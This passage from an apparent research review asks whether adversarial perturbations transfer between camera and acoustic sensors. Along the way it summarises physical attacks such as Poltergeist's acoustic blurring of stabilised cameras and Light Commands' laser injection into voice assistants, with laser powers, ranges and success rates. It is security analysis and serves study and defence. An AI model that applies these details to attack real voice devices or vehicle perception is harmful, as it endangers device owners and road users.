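A perturbation might carry over from photographs to sound because only the final layers of the sonar classifiers were retrained, so they still rely largely on features learned from photographs. A pattern that disturbs those features in a photograph might also disturb them in a spectrogram. The model condition could then hold between a camera system and a sonar system, much as BLIP-2 perturbations worked best on video-language models that contained parts of BLIP-2.

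An ordinary printed pattern would still fail the sensor condition because it makes no sound. An attacker would have to add the pattern to the spectrogram digitally or find a sound that produces it there.

Most patterns computed on photographs don't match any sound exactly, as with the edited spectrograms described earlier. Each spectrogram in the sonar simulation has 129 × 94 = 12,126 values, but software computes them all from only 6,000 pressure readings. A pattern would therefore usually have to change before a loudspeaker could play it.

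A small change to a spectrogram can also require a large change in the sound. Suppose the spectrogram's 0 to 255 brightness scale covers 70 decibels. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 levels can then change the sound at that point by up to 4.4 decibels, which multiplies or divides its power by about 2.75. To darken part of the spectrogram, the attacker would have to cancel existing sound, which requires precise timing.

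A search found no test of transfer from photographs to spectrograms, only related work. *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020) tested adversarial spectrograms on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, three architectures originally designed for image classification. But the perturbations came from sound data, so this was transfer between spectrograms.

Even there, transfer depended on how the software represented the sound. Perturbations transferred least between networks that used MFCCs, a compact description of a sound's spectrum, more with ordinary spectrograms, and most with spectrograms based on wavelets, which are short wave patterns of different lengths. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) reports the same order. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019) also applied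 image attacks to spectrograms, but again computed the perturbations on sound.

The missing test would be simple to run. Researchers could compute a universal pattern using only photographs and an ImageNet network, add it to spectrograms, and compare the sound classifier's errors with those caused by a random pattern of the same size. They could then convert the altered spectrograms into sound and back to measure how much of the effect remains. If the universal pattern caused more errors than the random one, that would show that the two models share a weakness, but an attack on a camera still wouldn't reach the microphone.

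### Conversions between forms of energy

Signal injection can cross between light and sound because sensors respond to more than the quantity they are meant to measure. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of these unintended responses, divides physical signals into seven forms: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. Each cell in its seven-by-seven table represents a conversion from one form to another. A sensor may be vulnerable if a chain of conversions turns the attacker's signal into an electrical signal that the sensor records.

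Xiao and colleagues distinguish two types of signal that cause unintended sensor responses. An out-of-range signal has the right physical form but the wrong strength or frequency. A cross-field signal has a different physical form from the one the sensor is meant to measure. The next table gives examples and shows whether each one crosses between the electromagnetic and mechanical families used earlier.

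| Injected signal | Sensor | What happens | Type | Crosses families? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong laser light | Camera | The light overloads the image sensor | Out-of-range | No |
| Ultrasound | Microphone | The circuit distorts it into an audible-range signal | Out-of-range | No |
| Sound | Gyroscope | The sound shakes a small moving part | Cross-field | No |
| Laser light | Microphone | The light moves the membrane or affects the circuit | Cross-field | Yes |
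| Radio waves | Microphone | The wiring acts as an antenna | Cross-field | Yes |

The seven-by-seven table lists which conversions are possible, but some may be too weak to matter. Xiao and colleagues note that ordinary radio interference rarely affects the tiny mechanical parts of motion sensors, probably because its wavelength is far too long. They also found no attack that directly exploited heat, which is hard to send over a distance and changes a sensor's temperature slowly.

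The review leaves out physical adversarial examples, such as printed patches, because they don't exploit a flaw in the sensor. A camera that photographs a patch is working correctly. A 2020 review by Yan, Shin and colleagues, also called *SoK* for short, excludes attacks that alter the thing being measured, as do Giechaskiel and Rasmussen. Attack rates from signal injection research are therefore not evidence that patches transfer.

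The radio branch of this research has a simple formula that makes the difference clear. In Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference, the voltage in an attacked circuit is

V = V_true + T(V_adv).

V_true is the voltage the circuit should have, V_adv is the attacker's signal, and T describes how that signal gets into the circuit. T depends on details such as distance, angle and the device's casing, so an attacker who wants precise control has to design V_adv for a particular T, and success on one device doesn't imply success on another.

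### Sound that blurs a camera's images

Many cameras use motion sensors to reduce blur. An accelerometer or gyroscope measures the camera's shaking, and the stabiliser shifts the lens, the image sensor or the finished image to compensate. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses sound to make a small mass inside the motion sensor vibrate at its natural frequency. The motion sensor then reports movement although the camera is still, and the stabiliser blurs the picture by correcting for it.

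The sound acts on a motion sensor, which is an effect within the mechanical family. The attack reaches the camera only because the stabiliser uses that sensor's readings, so a camera without such a stabiliser would not be vulnerable in this way.

For rotation around the direction in which the camera points, the blur angle is

β = ωT,

where ω is the false rotation speed and T is the exposure time. A false reading of 0.5 radians per second during an exposure of 1/50 second gives an angle of 0.01 radians. A point 500 pixels from the centre of rotation would then smear over about 5 pixels.

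The attacker's model has only four adjustable values: false acceleration in three directions and false rotation around one axis. A digital perturbation of a small colour image can adjust about 150,000. Ji and colleagues searched for values that would mislead an object detector, using only its predictions and confidence scores. With so few values to adjust, it is unsurprising that hiding an object is much easier than making the detector report a particular one.

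In simulations on 400 road images, the attack hid every object of interest from all five detectors. It also created an object from a set of road-related classes in 87.9% of cases, averaged over detectors and datasets. When the attacker chose the exact class in advance, success ranged from 16.6% to 46.2%. The perfect hiding rate may be weak evidence that the search for good values helped, since enough blur of almost any kind will hide an object. Ji and colleagues showed that ordinary blur of medium strength could hide a car.

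For the physical test, they mounted a phone in a moving car and put a speaker about 10 centimetres from it. They recorded one five-second video for each combination of scene and goal. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Scene | Hide an object | Create a chosen object | Change an object's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | 98.1% | 17.1% | 81.4% |
| City crossroads | 100% | 75.7% | 54.4% |
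| Tunnel | 100% | 43.9% | 15.0% |
| Campus road | 95.2% | 37.9% | 21.7% |

The averages were 98.3% for hiding, 43.7% for creating and 43.1% for changing the class. There were only 12 short videos, so the differences between scenes may be due to chance. Ji and colleagues also give no error rates for the same scenes without the sound, so the car's own movement could have caused some of the failures. They did not attack a camera built into a vehicle. Producing the same false reading took more power at greater distances, and they tested distances up to about 1.2 metres.

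Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, tested low-frequency sound on a webcam without an image stabiliser. They displayed 100 photographs on a monitor, filmed them with the webcam, and ran the detector YOLOv11 on the recordings. In two frequency bands below 200 Hz, the detection rate fell by nearly 10%. They suggest the sound shook the camera's housing or its loosely held autofocus lens.

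This is weak evidence for an attack from a distance, because the researchers mounted the webcam rigidly on the speaker, so vibration could reach it without travelling through the air. They argue that low frequencies could travel further than ultrasound, but did not measure the effect at any distance.

Their detection rate is also hard to interpret. They define it as the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, so an object the detector misses completely isn't counted, and a confident false detection raises the rate. The number of missed objects could therefore have risen by more or less than the reported figure suggests.

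### Light that a microphone registers as sound

In Light Commands, the laser attack on smart speakers described earlier, light enters the microphone through the opening meant for sound and can produce a signal in two ways. Xiao and colleagues describe only the first, in which light is converted to heat, heat to movement, and movement to voltage. Light can also create a current directly in the microphone's chip. When Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone and aimed the laser at different parts, the signal was strongest when the light hit the chip. After they covered the chip with opaque resin, light on the chip no longer had any effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They concluded that both routes exist and that their attacks probably used a combination.

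They then tested four spoken commands on 17 voice-controlled devices. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised all four commands correctly three times in a row. At a distance of 30 centimetres, every device was vulnerable, although one test of a smart speaker with its maker's own assistant used only three commands. The laser power needed ranged from 0.5 to 60 milliwatts.

Range varied greatly between devices. At 5 milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, two smart speakers responded along the full length of a 110-metre corridor. At 60 milliwatts, the four phones and tablets had maximum ranges of between 5 and 20 metres. Xiao and colleagues give 25 metres as the maximum range of laser attacks on microphones, which doesn't match these results.

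The colour of the light made little difference, as red and blue lasers produced signals of similar strength across the whole range of human hearing. The signal depends on how the brightness changes over time, which the attacker matches to a spoken command. Because the speech recogniser only has to work normally, the attack doesn't need an adversarial perturbation.

### Why neither attack is transfer

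Poltergeist and Light Commands both cross between light and sound, but in each case the attacker designs the signal for the target. In Poltergeist, the attacker tunes the sound to the camera's motion sensor and chooses the blur using the object detector's outputs. In Light Commands, the attacker designs the laser signal for the microphone from the start.

Poltergeist combines signal injection with an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker optimises the blur to cause errors. The attack still isn't transfer between sensors, because nobody first designed the sound to mislead a model that takes audio as input.

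In a control test, Ji and colleagues played white noise, people talking and single tones near the phone at the same volume as the attack sound. None of these produced a comparable false reading. An adversarial recording made for a speech recogniser normally sounds much like ordinary speech, so it would probably have little effect on this phone's stabiliser, and the attack would fail the sensor condition before the object detector was involved. However, they tested only one phone, and another motion sensor might respond to different frequencies.

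Transfer in the opposite direction, from a visual pattern to a microphone, looks even less promising. A printed pattern under steady light reflects a constant amount of it, so it gives the microphone no changing signal to register as speech. Even an adversarial video shown at 30 frames per second can carry changes only up to 15 Hz, below the range of human hearing.

### The search for a direct test

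Four searches of preprints found no experiment that tested transfer between an electromagnetic and a mechanical sensor. They covered transfer from images to spectrograms, from vision to sound, between vision and touch, and in wearable accelerometers. They did not cover seismic sensors, more recent sonar research, or the reuse of image networks for sound in general. The searches were too brief to rule out such an experiment, even in the areas they covered.

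For accelerometers, the closest result was *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), which concerns transfer within wearable sensing. A test of transfer from video to accelerometers would compute a perturbation on video of a moving person and measure its effect on a model that uses data from the person's accelerometer. An adversarial pattern printed on the person's shirt wouldn't change the accelerometer's readings, but a change in how the person walks could affect both sensors.

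Existing attacks on models that process sound and video together perturb both inputs jointly, so they test transfer between models rather than from video to sound. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports an average success rate of 31.7% on models not used to compute the perturbations. Hiding parts of both inputs during the computation improved this rate by up to 13.8%.

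*SoundBreak* (2026) perturbs only the sound given to models that also process images and text. Its strongest attack succeeded 89.12% of the time on AVQA, a set of questions about videos with sound. The perturbations mostly failed on other models and were highly specific to the part of the model that processes sound. If sound perturbations seldom transfer even between models that take sound, there is little reason to expect perturbations made for photographs to transfer to those models more often.

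Touch sensors may offer the best chance of testing cross-modal transfer physically. Many recent ones contain a small camera that films a soft pad from the inside as an object presses into it. Their output is an image, so image networks can process it. A raised pattern on the object could appear both in an ordinary photograph and in the shape of the pad.

It is unclear whether the model condition would hold. In *Cross-Sensor Touch Generation*, Rodriguez, Dou and colleagues (2025) note that most touch models work with only one sensor design. They convert images from one touch sensor into the form another would produce, so that models trained for one sensor can use data from the other to estimate an object's position or control a robot. They did not test adversarial perturbations. If ordinary touch data need converting between two touch sensors, a pattern computed on photographs could easily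 lose its effect on a touch model, even if the sensor recorded the pattern's shape clearly.
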